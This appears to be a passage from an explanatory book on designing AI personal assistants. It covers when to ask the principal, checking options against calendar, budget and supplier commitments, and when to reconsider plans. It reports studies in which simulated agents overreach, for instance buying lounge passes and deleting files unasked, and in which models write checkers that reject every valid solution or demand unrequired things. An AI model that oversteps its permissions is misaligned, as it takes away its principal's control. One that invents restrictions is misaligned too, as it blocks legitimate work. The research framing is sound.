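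An assistant that asks and then acts after a fixed time-out does so without checking how much harm acting might do. If r is the probability that the principal replies in time, the expected loss from asking is q plus (1 − r) times the expected loss from whatever the assistant does when she doesn't reply. In the train example, if r is 0.6, asking has an expected loss of 5 + 0.4 × 48, or about 24, if the assistant drops the train when it hears nothing, and 5 + 0.4 × 80, or 37, if it books the train. When she doesn't reply, the assistant should therefore choose whichever of acting and excluding has the smaller expected loss, which here is excluding. If r is only 0.05, asking has an expected loss of about 51, more than the 48 from dropping the train, so the assistant should drop it without asking her.

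Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of steps. An agent could ask its user, wait, delay the meeting to give the user longer, ask again, and decide for itself only at the end. To compare sequences, the designers estimated how good the user's decision and the agent's decision would be, how soon the user would reply, and what the delay would cost the other people involved. The value of asking and then taking the decision back at time T is

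EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_user − W(t)] dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt)[Q_agent − W(T)]

where P(t) describes how likely a reply is at time t, W(t) is the cost of having kept others waiting until then, and the two Qs are the quality of each party's decision. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers silence. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message at their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to present at a research meeting.

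For a small meeting with the user in the office, the designers' figures valued deciding at once at 14.8, asking and waiting forever at −277, and asking and then taking the decision back at 41.9. For a large meeting that a user away from the department would attend only passively, asking first and deciding at once were both worth 14.6. The value of asking therefore depended on where the user was as well as on the decision.

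The designers also varied their model's penalty for delaying a meeting. As the penalty increased, the number of situations in which the agent would ask first rose and then fell. The agent could safely delay the meeting without asking when the penalty was small, and could safely leave the meeting alone when it was large. The rule for commitments behaves the same way, because asking prevents the most loss when acting and excluding both have high expected losses.

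Some of the changes did not depend on weighing. The agents could no longer delay the same meeting four times. Users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require the agent to ask whenever they were in their offices at meeting time. The planning program treated these constraints as absolute, discarding any plan with a chance of violating them, including plans whose early steps might later leave the agent with only forbidden actions. This approach is much closer to Bratman's filter than to a calculation of expected loss.

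In seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that after the redesign no agent repeated any of the four failures, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. The evidence comes from the designers' own research group and has no comparison group, so it shows that the redesign worked there but not how much each change contributed. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late, and others disliked having their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and social norms among the problems its designers had not expected.

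### Choosing something reversible while waiting

Delaying a meeting left time for an answer, and an assistant can often do the same by choosing an option that the principal can undo. Suppose it finds the Edinburgh train at eleven at night, and a refundable ticket costs 12 more than an ordinary one. Buying the refundable ticket and asking her at breakfast costs a total of 17, compared with an expected loss of 48 from excluding the train. If the train is sure to have seats, waiting until breakfast to book costs even less. If there is an even chance that it will sell out overnight, waiting has an expected loss of 24 before counting the cost of asking, so the refundable ticket is better.

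This works only if the assistant follows up before the refund expires. If the principal hasn't answered by then, the assistant should cancel, for the same reason that silence should have led it to drop the train. An action can also be reversible for the principal but not for other people. She can cancel a restaurant table at no charge, but if the assistant has told her sister that dinner might move, her sister may already have rearranged her evening. The agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times chose a small, reversible step every time.

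### Whether language models ask

In Electric Elves, a planning program determined when agents asked. Language models have to recognise that something is missing and then ask about the right thing. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 400 travel-planning scenarios. A simulated user starts with a vague request for, say, a flight and a hotel. The user reveals preferences only indirectly, and only when the model asks about them or the conversation has gone several turns without progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. For each part of the trip, the model chooses from a list in which most options violate at least one preference.

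When they could choose only one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences, 34%, but only 26% through its own questions. Across the eleven models, between 11% and 34% of the questions touched on a real preference. Longer conversations did not reliably help, because models often repeated themselves or went off topic. Qian and colleagues also found that models often guessed early and rarely asked too much.

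Asking well was not enough, either, since Claude Sonnet 4 learned more than the other two leading models but scored slightly lower. An assistant could ask about Friday, hear about the dinner, and still recommend the 8.40 train. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current ones do. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested did hold back when a search result pointed to a second record.

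Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether answers help a model identify what someone wants in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. They generated 500 planning problems in five standard domains, such as stacking blocks or directing planetary rovers. In each problem, a person has up to six goals but has told the robot only some of them, because the person is mistaken about the robot's situation. The model received the stated goals and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all the person's goals.

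In the first experiment, no model asked a question. This is weak evidence that models don't ask, because the prompts told them to name the goals in a single reply. In the second, the models had to write questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered them. On the block-stacking problems, Google's Gemma model went from 13% completely right to 42% with one wording of the prompt, and from 11% to 47% with another. But on the rover problems, Alibaba's Qwen model fell from 52% right to 37% with the first wording. Across all domains, a prompt without questions gave the best results.

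One likely reason is that the answers led models to add goals the person didn't have. With the first wording, Qwen did this in 11% of its answers before asking and 36% afterwards. The simulated person also made mistakes, sometimes by adding false claims to otherwise correct answers. These were small, openly available models, and a real principal knows her own plans better than the simulated person did. An assistant could still make the same kind of error, for example by ruling out the whole weekend when its principal says "I'm seeing my sister."

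### Whether people's answers protect them

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason to doubt the rule's assumption that the assistant makes no mistake once the principal answers. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

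One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User sets rules |
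|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the people who set their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. The gap between them and the model-reviewed group was 14.5 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan can't say why they approved more than the other groups, partly because they saw only the actions their "ask" rules sent back. The study was also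 a simulation, with no real money or messages at stake.

Approving an overreaching action isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may decide they want a lounge pass after all. A better measure for commitments comes from people who had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action. When it later asked them about such actions, they approved 24 of 56. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Others may have still held the commitment but given in when asked, as a diner who limits herself to one glass of wine might accept a second when it is offered.

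Suppose the principal has promised to be at the dinner, and there is a 43% chance that she would approve the late train without noticing the clash. Asking at p = 0.2 then has an expected loss of 5 + 0.43 × 80, or about 39. This is less than the 48 for excluding the train, but excluding becomes better once the chance of a careless yes passes about 54%. The assistant can lower that chance by naming the clash in its question. "This train gets in after your dinner with your sister. Is the dinner still on?" is much harder to approve without thinking than "Book the 8.40 arrival?" If she reads the first question and still wants the train, she has changed her plans, which she is entitled to do.

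### Many small questions

If each question carries a loss of 5, eighteen in a day add up to 90, even if each is worth asking on its own. Questions also become more annoying as they pile up. Suppose the loss from asking is 5 for the first question of the day and rises by 1 with each later one, and the assistant faces eighteen decisions with p at 0.02. Acting has an expected loss of 8 each time, so the assistant should ask about three of them and act on the rest. If one of the eighteen had p at 0.2, asking about it would reduce the expected loss by 43, while asking about any of the others would reduce it by 3 at most. The assistant should therefore consider the day's decisions together and ask where a question reduces the expected loss most.

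The assistant can also put several questions in one message. If interrupting her accounts for 4 of the 5, and reading and answering accounts for 1, six separate questions add up to 30 and one message containing all six adds up to 10. Some questions, such as one about a fare that expires at noon, can't wait for the others. Sometimes a single answer makes the rest unnecessary. Once the assistant knows whether she is free on Friday evening, it can settle the train, the hotel check-in and a colleague's invitation to drinks.

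With batching, an extra question in an existing message counts as a loss of only 1, so it seems worth asking whenever p is above 0.25%. An assistant that followed this reasoning could send her twenty questions every evening, and she would probably start approving them all.

Yan suggests two other ways to reduce the number of questions. After a principal has approved several messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule that allows them, while still asking about new recipients. For a reversible action, it could show a short countdown and go ahead unless she cancels. The countdown treats silence as consent, so it suits actions with a small expected loss but not booking the late train.

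### Questions that reveal private facts

A question meant to protect a commitment can reveal it to other people. If the assistant asks "Does this clash with your appointment at the fertility clinic?" while the principal is sharing her screen in a meeting, her colleagues learn about the appointment. A question can also reveal something the assistant has only guessed. If it asks whether she keeps Friday evenings free for the Sabbath, anyone who sees the message learns what it has inferred about her religion, and she may be offended if the guess is wrong.

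The assistant could ask instead, "This train arrives at 8.40 on Friday. Does that suit you?" But a vague question does less to remind her of the dinner, so she is more likely to say yes without thinking. The assistant can name the commitment when it knows that only she will see the message. On a shared screen or a phone that shows messages while locked, it can say that there may be a clash on Friday evening and leave the details for her to open in private.

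## Checking an option against known commitments

An assistant can know about a commitment and still miss that it rules out an option. Suppose a principal has to collect her son from school at 16:00, and a client invites her to a meeting at 14:00. The two appointments don't overlap on her calendar. But if the meeting takes at least an hour and the journey to the school takes 75 minutes, she will be at least 15 minutes late. To catch this, her assistant needs a record of her commitments that it can calculate with, and a test of whether she can do everything in it.

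### Recording commitments so that a program can check them

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham (2016), in *Why Knowledge Representation Matters*, describes a design he proposed in 2009, with one database for a planner's beliefs and another for its intentions. The software has to keep each database consistent, both internally and with the other. If the planner intends to catch a bus and then learns that it no longer runs, the intention has to change. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) makes this precise by writing each intention as a pair (a, t), an action and the time for it. It also assumes that the planner has already decided on any new intention, so the database has to make room for it. An assistant has to check an option against the principal's commitments before anyone adopts it, because making room for it could mean dropping something the principal has settled.

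Shoham and his colleagues built the idea into Timeful, a calendar app that came out in 2014 and that Google bought the following year. People usually keep meetings in a calendar, errands in a to-do list and much of the rest in their heads, although all of it has to fit into the same hours. Timeful stored everything in one format, the "intention object", which held a description, the times when the user could do the thing and when she should, its duration, and conditions such as a place or required tools. Users saw four types (events, tasks, habits and projects), but the scheduling software treated them all as the same kind of object.

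Timeful also required each task to have a date to do it on or a date to do it by, and the app put it on the calendar next to the meetings. This requirement reflected Shoham's view that "I intend to read this book" is a poor basic unit, because it leaves unclear what the person has committed to and how the intention would lead her to act. Intending to read it from 2 to 4 on Saturday is better, and she can loosen that to two or three hours at some point in the weekend. A filter also needs dates, because an undated intention to read a book never clashes with anything. There is always another day, so an assistant could fill every free evening, one at a time, without finding a conflict.

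Budgets and promises need a time scope too, although theirs is a period instead of an hour. An assistant also has to store things that a calendar can leave out, such as amounts of money and the details its principal has left open. Its records for the café owner might look like this:

| | School pickup | Monthly budget | Supplier promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she has settled | Being at the school | Spending at most £1,500 on equipment and travel | Buying all the café's coffee beans from one roaster |
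| Time scope | 16:00 today | This month | Until 31 December |
| What she has left open | How she gets there | What she buys | How much she buys, and when |
| Who relies on it | Her son and the school | Nobody else | The roaster |
| Where the assistant learned it | Her calendar | Her spreadsheet | Her email to the roaster |

### Testing whether everything fits in the time

The test asks whether she can carry out the option and all her commitments together. For times, a program can treat this as a simple temporal problem, which is a list of moments with limits on the gaps between pairs of them. Count minutes from noon, and let s be the start of the meeting, e its end and a her arrival at the school. The meeting lasts between 60 and 90 minutes, the journey takes at least 75, and 16:00 is minute 240:

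60 ≤ e − s ≤ 90

a − e ≥ 75

a ≤ 240

The meeting must end by 14:45 to leave 75 minutes for the journey. If she can keep it to an hour, it must start by 13:45.

A program solves the general problem by looking for a loop of limits that can't all hold. It rewrites each limit as a maximum for one moment minus another, so that "the meeting lasts at least 60 minutes" becomes s − e ≤ −60. For the 14:00 invitation, the meeting starts no earlier than minute 120, and the maximums around the loop add up as follows:

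(s − e) + (e − a) + (a − noon) + (noon − s) ≤ −60 − 75 + 240 − 120 = −15

The left side is always zero, so these limits contradict each other. If no loop has a negative total, some timetable satisfies every limit. The work for a standard algorithm grows with the cube of the number of moments, so a day with 20 appointments takes about 69,000 small steps, a tiny fraction of a second. The assistant can also use the loop to tell her that the meeting, the journey and the pickup together need 15 minutes more than she has.

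The 13:45 limit holds only if she decides when the meeting ends. If the client decides, the meeting could last the full 90 minutes, so it must start by 13:15. A simple temporal problem can't represent this difference, because it checks only whether *some* length between 60 and 90 minutes works. The assistant therefore has to record who controls each duration, and the plan has to work for every length that someone else might choose.

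### Merging a new plan with existing ones

Martha Pollack, who helped design the 1988 architecture, later led a project on software that checks a user's plans against each other. Pollack notes in *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (2001) that commercial calendars of the time stored an activity as a block marked "free" or "busy". Her prototype, the Plan Management Agent (PMA), stored an activity's steps and the links between them, so a user could commit to the activity before choosing a time or method. In her example, a medical office schedules a diagnostic test for 15 December, and PMA adds a reminder to the patient for 13 December. If the test is too close to another test it might interfere with, PMA reports the conflict and suggests a different schedule.

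PMA treated compatibility as a question of whether it could merge a new plan into the existing ones. The project started from COMBINE, an algorithm by Qiang Yang, which works in three steps:

1. Find every threat, meaning a place where one plan could interfere with the other. If the café owner lends out her van at two and also plans to drive to the school, the loan threatens the drive.
2. List the ways to remove each threat, such as lending the van after the pickup.
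3. Search for a set of these changes that work together.

Yang's method could only put steps in order. Pollack's group added clock times, durations and plans with conditional branches.

The problem is harder when the order of tasks isn't fixed. Suppose the café owner also plans to ring her accountant for half an hour, at any time between noon and 14:30, when his office closes. She can't do this during the meeting, so the call must come before or after it. An "either/or" between limits turns a simple temporal problem into a disjunctive one, and a program may have to try many combinations. Ten tasks in no fixed order make 45 pairs, and each pair has two possible orders, which gives about 35 trillion combinations. A good solver rejects most of these without trying each one. Pollack reports that her group's algorithm was about a hundred times faster than the previous best.

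PMA also returned "forced constraints", Pollack's term for any extra constraints that the user would have to accept for the new plan to fit. If the café owner takes a 13:15 meeting, it ends at 14:15 at the earliest, too late for a half-hour call to her accountant before the office closes. The meeting therefore fits only if she rings by 12:45. A 13:30 meeting fits if it ends by 14:45. An assistant should state these conditions when it proposes the meeting and record them if she accepts. If it only answered "compatible", she would be left to discover them during the afternoon.

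A conditional plan can help when she doesn't control how long the 13:30 meeting lasts. She could take the 75-minute bus if the meeting ends by 14:45 and a 50-minute taxi if it runs later. Even if it lasts until 15:00, she would arrive at 15:50. This plan works for every meeting length, but only if she can still pay the £45 fare when the meeting ends. PMA could also estimate the cost of a new plan given the plans already adopted, which matters more for weighing options than for excluding them.

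### Checking a budget

A budget needs only addition, but the assistant has to add the right amounts. The café owner allows £1,500 for equipment and travel this month. She has spent £900 and earmarked £250 for servicing the coffee machine. Her spreadsheet shows £600 unspent, so a £410 grinder looks affordable. The test is

spent + earmarked + price ≤ allowed

and 900 + 250 + 410 comes to 1,560, so the grinder fails by £60. Only £350 is really available.

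The purpose of a purchase can change the result. If the £410 pays for a maintenance contract that includes the service, it uses the earmarked money, so the total is £900 + £410 = £1,310 and the contract passes. The grinder can also pass under an added condition, such as payment in two monthly instalments of £205, as long as the assistant counts the second instalment against next month's budget.

Commitments about time and money also affect each other. If the café owner takes the 13:30 meeting, the assistant should set aside the £45 taxi fare until the meeting ends, which leaves £305. A £320 grinder and the taxi fare would each fit the budget alone, but together they would exceed it by £15. An assistant that checks each option against each commitment separately will miss clashes like this one.

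### Checking a promise to one supplier

To check an order against the promise to the roaster, the assistant compares the seller of any coffee beans with the roaster's name and rejects an order from anyone else, whatever the price. It is harder to decide whether an order falls under the promise. Beans from another roaster clearly do, and a new grinder doesn't. But she might order a tiramisu made with someone else's coffee, or accept free beans from a rival for a tasting evening. Both are fine if she promised to *buy* beans only from her roaster, but neither is if she promised to *serve* only his coffee. The assistant should therefore keep her actual words alongside its own summary of them.

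### Checking again as the plan fills in

In the 1988 design, Bratman and colleagues ran every proposed subplan through the filter, and the café owner's assistant has to do the same. Suppose it accepts a meeting at the client's office that starts at 13:00 and will end by 14:30. It then books her a coach that leaves at 15:00 and reaches the school at 16:15, and orders the client a hamper that contains another roaster's beans. The meeting was compatible with her commitments because she had at least one way to attend it and keep them, but this coach makes her late for the school pickup and this hamper breaks the promise.

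For the same reason, the assistant should test an option against what the principal has settled, not its own guesses about the rest. The café owner has settled on being at the school at 16:00 but hasn't decided how to get there. If the assistant assumes the owner will take the bus, it will reject the 14:00 meeting, even though the owner could attend and take a taxi if the meeting ends by 15:10. Ruling out the cash lunch in the earlier book example would be the same mistake.

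Testing one completion of a partial plan can prove that an option fits, but not that it clashes, because another completion might work. Before an assistant reports a clash, it should try the other completions its principal would accept, not every one that is physically possible. If the café owner has given up taxis to save money, the 14:00 meeting is inadmissible even if a taxi would get her there on time. The assistant should also mark its own guesses in the record, such as the bus, so that it can drop them without treating this as a change to her plans.

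### Leaky and clogged filters

A filter is leaky if it lets through options that are incompatible with existing plans, and clogged if it blocks options that are compatible. Bratman and colleagues were willing to accept some of both errors to limit the computation the filter needs. They suggested checking only for conflicts that a program can detect quickly, such as overlaps in time and place, or using quick rules of thumb that are sometimes wrong.

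A check that only looks for overlapping appointments is too lenient, since it accepts the 14:00 meeting. *WorldTravel* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, uses a stricter rule, in which each activity must start after the previous one ends, plus travel time and a buffer for arriving. This rule is too strict if the buffer is too long. If the café owner's assistant insisted on half an hour, it would reject a 13:15 meeting that she could attend. Small details can also make a check too strict. One prompt in *Roles with Rails* (2026) specifies that a slot may end exactly when a busy period starts, because a checker that counts this as an overlap rejects every pair of back-to-back meetings.

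The speed of the arithmetic matters less than it did in 1988. An assistant now spends more effort finding the inputs, such as today's travel time, who controls the length of a meeting, and what a promise covers. It can run the quick overlap check on every option and look up travel times only for those that pass.

Which mistake is worse depends on how easily the principal could replace a blocked option. In the earlier train example, the loss was 400 for breaching a commitment and 60 for wrongly excluding an option. Suppose 10 of every 100 options clash with a commitment. A strict filter lets through 5% of the clashing options and blocks 33% of the compatible ones, while a lax filter lets through 20% and blocks 1%.

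| Filter | Loss per 100 options, if a wrongly blocked option loses 60 | Loss per 100 options, if it loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,982 | 259 |
| Lax | 854 | 802 |

The lax filter is better when each option is hard to replace, such as the only caterer free on the day of a party. The strict filter is better when the assistant can choose from hundreds of similar trains, because blocking a few loses almost nothing.

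Principals are also less likely to notice when an assistant wrongly excludes an option than when it wrongly allows one. If a meeting makes the café owner late for the pickup, she will tell the assistant. But if it wrongly rejects a good meeting without telling her, she can't correct it, so it may keep making the same mistake. An assistant can reduce this problem by occasionally listing the options it has excluded and why.

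### Language models that judge conflicts directly

An assistant can check an option with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of formal constraints, or it can ask a language model whether the option fits. A solver makes no arithmetic mistakes, but someone has to write the constraints. A language model can read an email or calendar entry directly, but its answers are less reliable.

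*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested how well 13 language models could produce timetables for workshops, projects, nurses and university courses without tools. Over 1,132 problems, the best model, GPT-5.5, met all the firm constraints in 55.9% of cases, and the average was 15.2%. Most of these problems have hundreds of constraints, far more than planning one person's afternoon. On one set of easy nurse rosters, every model succeeded at least 87% of the time. Building a timetable is also harder than checking one option against it. More relevant to assistants, listing the same constraints in a different order changed how well some models did. A model's verdict on a meeting might therefore depend on the order of the calendar entries in its prompt, while a solver would find the same clashes in any order.

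Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *PACE*, tested a task closer to the assistant's. They wrote 3,249 requests for fictional people, each person having about 2,000 stored facts, and asked language models whether each request conflicted with those facts. On average, the answer depended on about four of the facts. The figures below show how often each model was wrong.

| Model | Conflicting requests, decisive facts only | Harmless requests, decisive facts only | Conflicting requests, all facts | Harmless requests, all facts |
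|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 1% | 35% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6% | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 4% | 55% | 5% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-4B let some conflicting requests through even when they saw only the relevant facts. Searching the facts for possible conflicts before judging reduced GPT-5.4-mini's error rate on conflicting requests only to 35%, about the same as when it saw all the facts. The search helped Qwen3-4B more. These models are small, so larger ones may do much better. GPT-5.4-mini also generated the requests and graded the answers, although people agreed with 93.5% of its grades in a sample.

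Kim and colleagues give an example of a conflict that a solver would miss. A user asks to register for an exam at 19:00. Her workshop ends at 18:10, she has to collect her documents from the hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. A solver with only these facts would find no conflict, because 18:10 plus 45 minutes is 18:55. She misses the exam only if reaching the hotel and collecting the documents takes more than five minutes. A person would assume that it does, and a language model might, but someone has to give a solver that estimate.

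### Language models that write the check

Another approach is to have a language model translate the problem into a program and let a solver find the answer. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compared this with having the model answer directly, on calendar, trip and meeting planning and on logic puzzles. Writing a program did worse in 15 of 24 comparisons, with models up to GPT-5. In the failures they read closely, most errors were constraints the model had written incorrectly, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver can't detect this kind of error, because the incorrectly written problem may still have a solution.

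A program that a model writes to check an option may just print an answer the model has already reached in its reasoning. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three models that write out their reasoning before the program. In 85% of the attempts, the model worked on solving the problem in its reasoning, although the prompt told it to leave this to the program. About 9% of the programs that ran then took some or all of their answer from that reasoning. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that simply printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were right. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, removed 97% of this behaviour without making the programs less accurate. An assistant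 could similarly have the model write a check without seeing the actual calendar, so that the model has no particular answer to copy.

Checkers that models write from scratch usually reject too many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed more closely, around nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution. One of these checkers banned any action missing from its list of permitted tools, and the list left out a harmless lookup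 that the task allowed. The model's own tests didn't reveal the mistake because its sample solution left out the lookup too.

Language models can also reject acceptable options when they judge a formulation themselves instead of writing code to check it. In *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model reviewed 73 mathematical formulations of a drone delivery problem. It wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected four, mainly because it demanded things that the task hadn't required. Small models tend to miss a conflict when they have to find it among many facts. Models that have to define what is acceptable tend to add requirements instead, so designers should expect this from an assistant that writes its own rules.

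### Dividing the work

Checks on time and money are much the same for every principal, so people can write and test them once, and the language model can fill in the times, amounts and names for each request. The main remaining risk is that the model fills them in wrongly, for instance by recording a 16:00 pickup as 6:00.

A principal who sees what the assistant has recorded can catch some of these errors. In U-Define, a planning tool by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), users mark each constraint as hard or soft. For hard constraints, a language model translates the user's words into formal logic and then back into plain language for the user to approve. A model checker, which examines every state a plan can reach, then tests the plan against these constraints, and a language model rates how well it meets the soft ones. Across 36 rules, the text of the logical translations was about 83% similar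 to versions written by a person. Many of the differences were only in wording, but some changed the meaning. For example, a rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became a rule that the cook must get a snack at some point, which would let through plans that break the original rule. Someone reading the translation could notice this. U-Define used older models, so current ones may translate more accurately.

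Designers can also test the check itself. The café owner's past weeks are compatible plans, because she carried them out. If the check rejects a week in which she got to every appointment and pickup, it is probably too strict. This test would expose the checkers that rejected everything in Yin and colleagues' study. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) develops tests that change a problem's data and compare the effect with what mathematical theory predicts. For example, raising a budget limit should never make an affordable purchase fail, so a check that rejects the purchase after the limit rises is wrong. A check that passes these tests could still contain other errors, and the paper proves limits on what the tests can detect.

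The assistant should also have no way to skip the check. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, did something similar for a chemistry database. Their language model could add records only through tools that checked each entry against the database's rules and returned any violation for the model to correct. A booking tool could likewise check time and budget before it pays for anything. It should take the times directly from the calendar, not from the model's summary. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) applies this principle to solvers, with a separate program that recalculates from the original problem whether a schedule works and ignores the solver's report.

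Promises like the one to the roaster are harder to check this way, because no formula determines whether the promise covers a tiramisu. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that many requirements have no independently verified check, and that using a second language model as the checker adds another source of error. It describes KnowNo, a robot planner that handles this by deciding when to ask for help. A language model scores several possible actions. The designers use examples with known answers to set a threshold, so that the actions scoring above it include the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts only if exactly one action scores above the threshold. An assistant could score "covered by the promise" and "not covered" in the same way, and ask the café owner if both pass. But the probability holds only if the examples resemble the new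 cases, and she has probably made too few promises of this kind to provide enough examples.

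## When a clashing option should be weighed instead of excluded

A filter either excludes an option or lets it through. Many options it lets through still make the principal's existing plans harder to carry out, and a few it excludes are good enough that she would want to hear about them.

### What a new plan adds to the cost of the old ones

Pollack and Horty (1999), in *There's More to Life Than Making Plans*, include assessing alternatives among the tasks of an agent that has plans to manage. For this task, Martha Pollack and the philosopher John Horty developed a measure called cost in context:

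cost in context = cost of old and new plans together − cost of old plans alone

In Pollack's example, a traveler is committed to catching a plane tomorrow afternoon but hasn't chosen between the airport van and a taxi when she has to decide whether to attend a lunchtime meeting. Suppose the van costs 20 and the taxi 45, and she takes the cheapest one that gets her there on time.

| Where the meeting is | Flight alone | Flight and meeting | Cost in context |
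|---|---|---|---|
| At her office, running too late for the van | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| At a hotel by the airport | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Judged on their own, the office meeting is free because she is already there, and the hotel meeting costs 20 to reach. Her existing commitments reverse that order, so the office meeting is worth attending only if its benefit is more than 25, while the hotel meeting may be worth attending even though she wouldn't have made the trip for it alone.

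The measure takes the benefit as known and calculates only the cost. Pollack's group also developed an "anytime" algorithm for this calculation, which can stop early with a rough answer and gives better answers the longer it runs. A rough answer is often enough. If the meeting is worth 100 to her, an assistant can stop once it has established that the added cost is below 45.

Cost in context measures the cost of the means of keeping a commitment, but not the loss from breaking it. The flight appears in both terms of the subtraction, and the late meeting changes only how she gets to the airport, which she had left open. If the meeting ran so late that even a taxi would miss the plane, she could not carry out both plans, so there would be no combined cost. An assistant that dropped the flight from the combined plans to get a figure would calculate 0 − 20 = −20, as if missing the plane saved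 her money.

The result also depends on what she has already committed to. If she had promised to share the van with a colleague, the office meeting would be inadmissible instead of 25 more expensive. An assistant should therefore use cost in context only to compare options that have passed the filter.

In *Locally Global Planning* (2000), the philosopher John Pollock (not the Pollack of the airport example) proposes a broader measure. He argues that the expected values of separate plans can't be properly compared, because each value depends on the agent's other plans. He proposes merging the plans into one master plan and judging a new plan by how much it adds to the master plan's value. This measure includes benefits that depend on other plans, such as the extra value of a museum pass to someone already staying all week. But it could also recommend replacing an old plan. If the flight is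 worth 300 to the traveller and an all-day meeting is worth 310, swapping them adds 10. She might reasonably make that swap herself, but an assistant that made it would be reopening a question she had settled, based on its guesses about what the flight and the meeting are worth to her.

### Caution and boldness

People sometimes need to reopen settled questions. The 1988 design allows this through a filter override, which brings back an incompatible option that meets preset conditions. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and the agent reconsiders its plan, and bold when the option doesn't trigger it and the agent keeps to its plan.

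"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" uses the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a faulty display, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a replacement. The cases differ in what Rosie finds on arrival.

| Situation | What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays |
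| 1b | The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the thinking took more time than it was worth |
| 2 | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay |
| 3 | A spare tube of another kind, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
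| 4a | A slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | Boldness doesn't pay |
| 4b | A slightly better spare, but comparing them would crowd out important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

In a fifth situation, the option is compatible with the plan, so it goes to deliberation as usual. Situations 1b and 4b show that which tube Rosie uses is only part of what matters. In 1b Rosie ends up with the better repair but is still worse off, and in 4b Rosie uses the inferior tube without having made a mistake.

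An ideal override would bring an option back only when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with such an override might as well adopt the new option whenever the override was triggered, since deliberation would always favor it. A real override has to rely on a quick, imperfect guess, so making it less sensitive avoids some pointless reconsideration but causes the agent to miss more good changes. How sensitive it should be depends on the stakes. If picture tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there may be a way to avoid using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If two tubes hardly differ, Rosie should use the one it brought.

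### Experiments on how often to reconsider

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld in 1990 to study such choices. As Cariani describes it, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes. The agent earns each hole's points by filling all its cells, and new holes appear as it works. The grid stands for an office where a robot delivers messages.

The agent deliberates by choosing a hole to fill. In the simpler version, it picks the hole with the most points. In the other, it divides a hole's points by a measure of the walking involved:

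likely value = points / (distance to the hole + 2 × the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

Once the agent has chosen a hole, it ignores new ones unless the override is triggered, which happens when

points of the new hole − points of the current hole > v

The experimenter sets v. A high v makes the agent bold, and a v of minus infinity makes it reconsider for every new hole.

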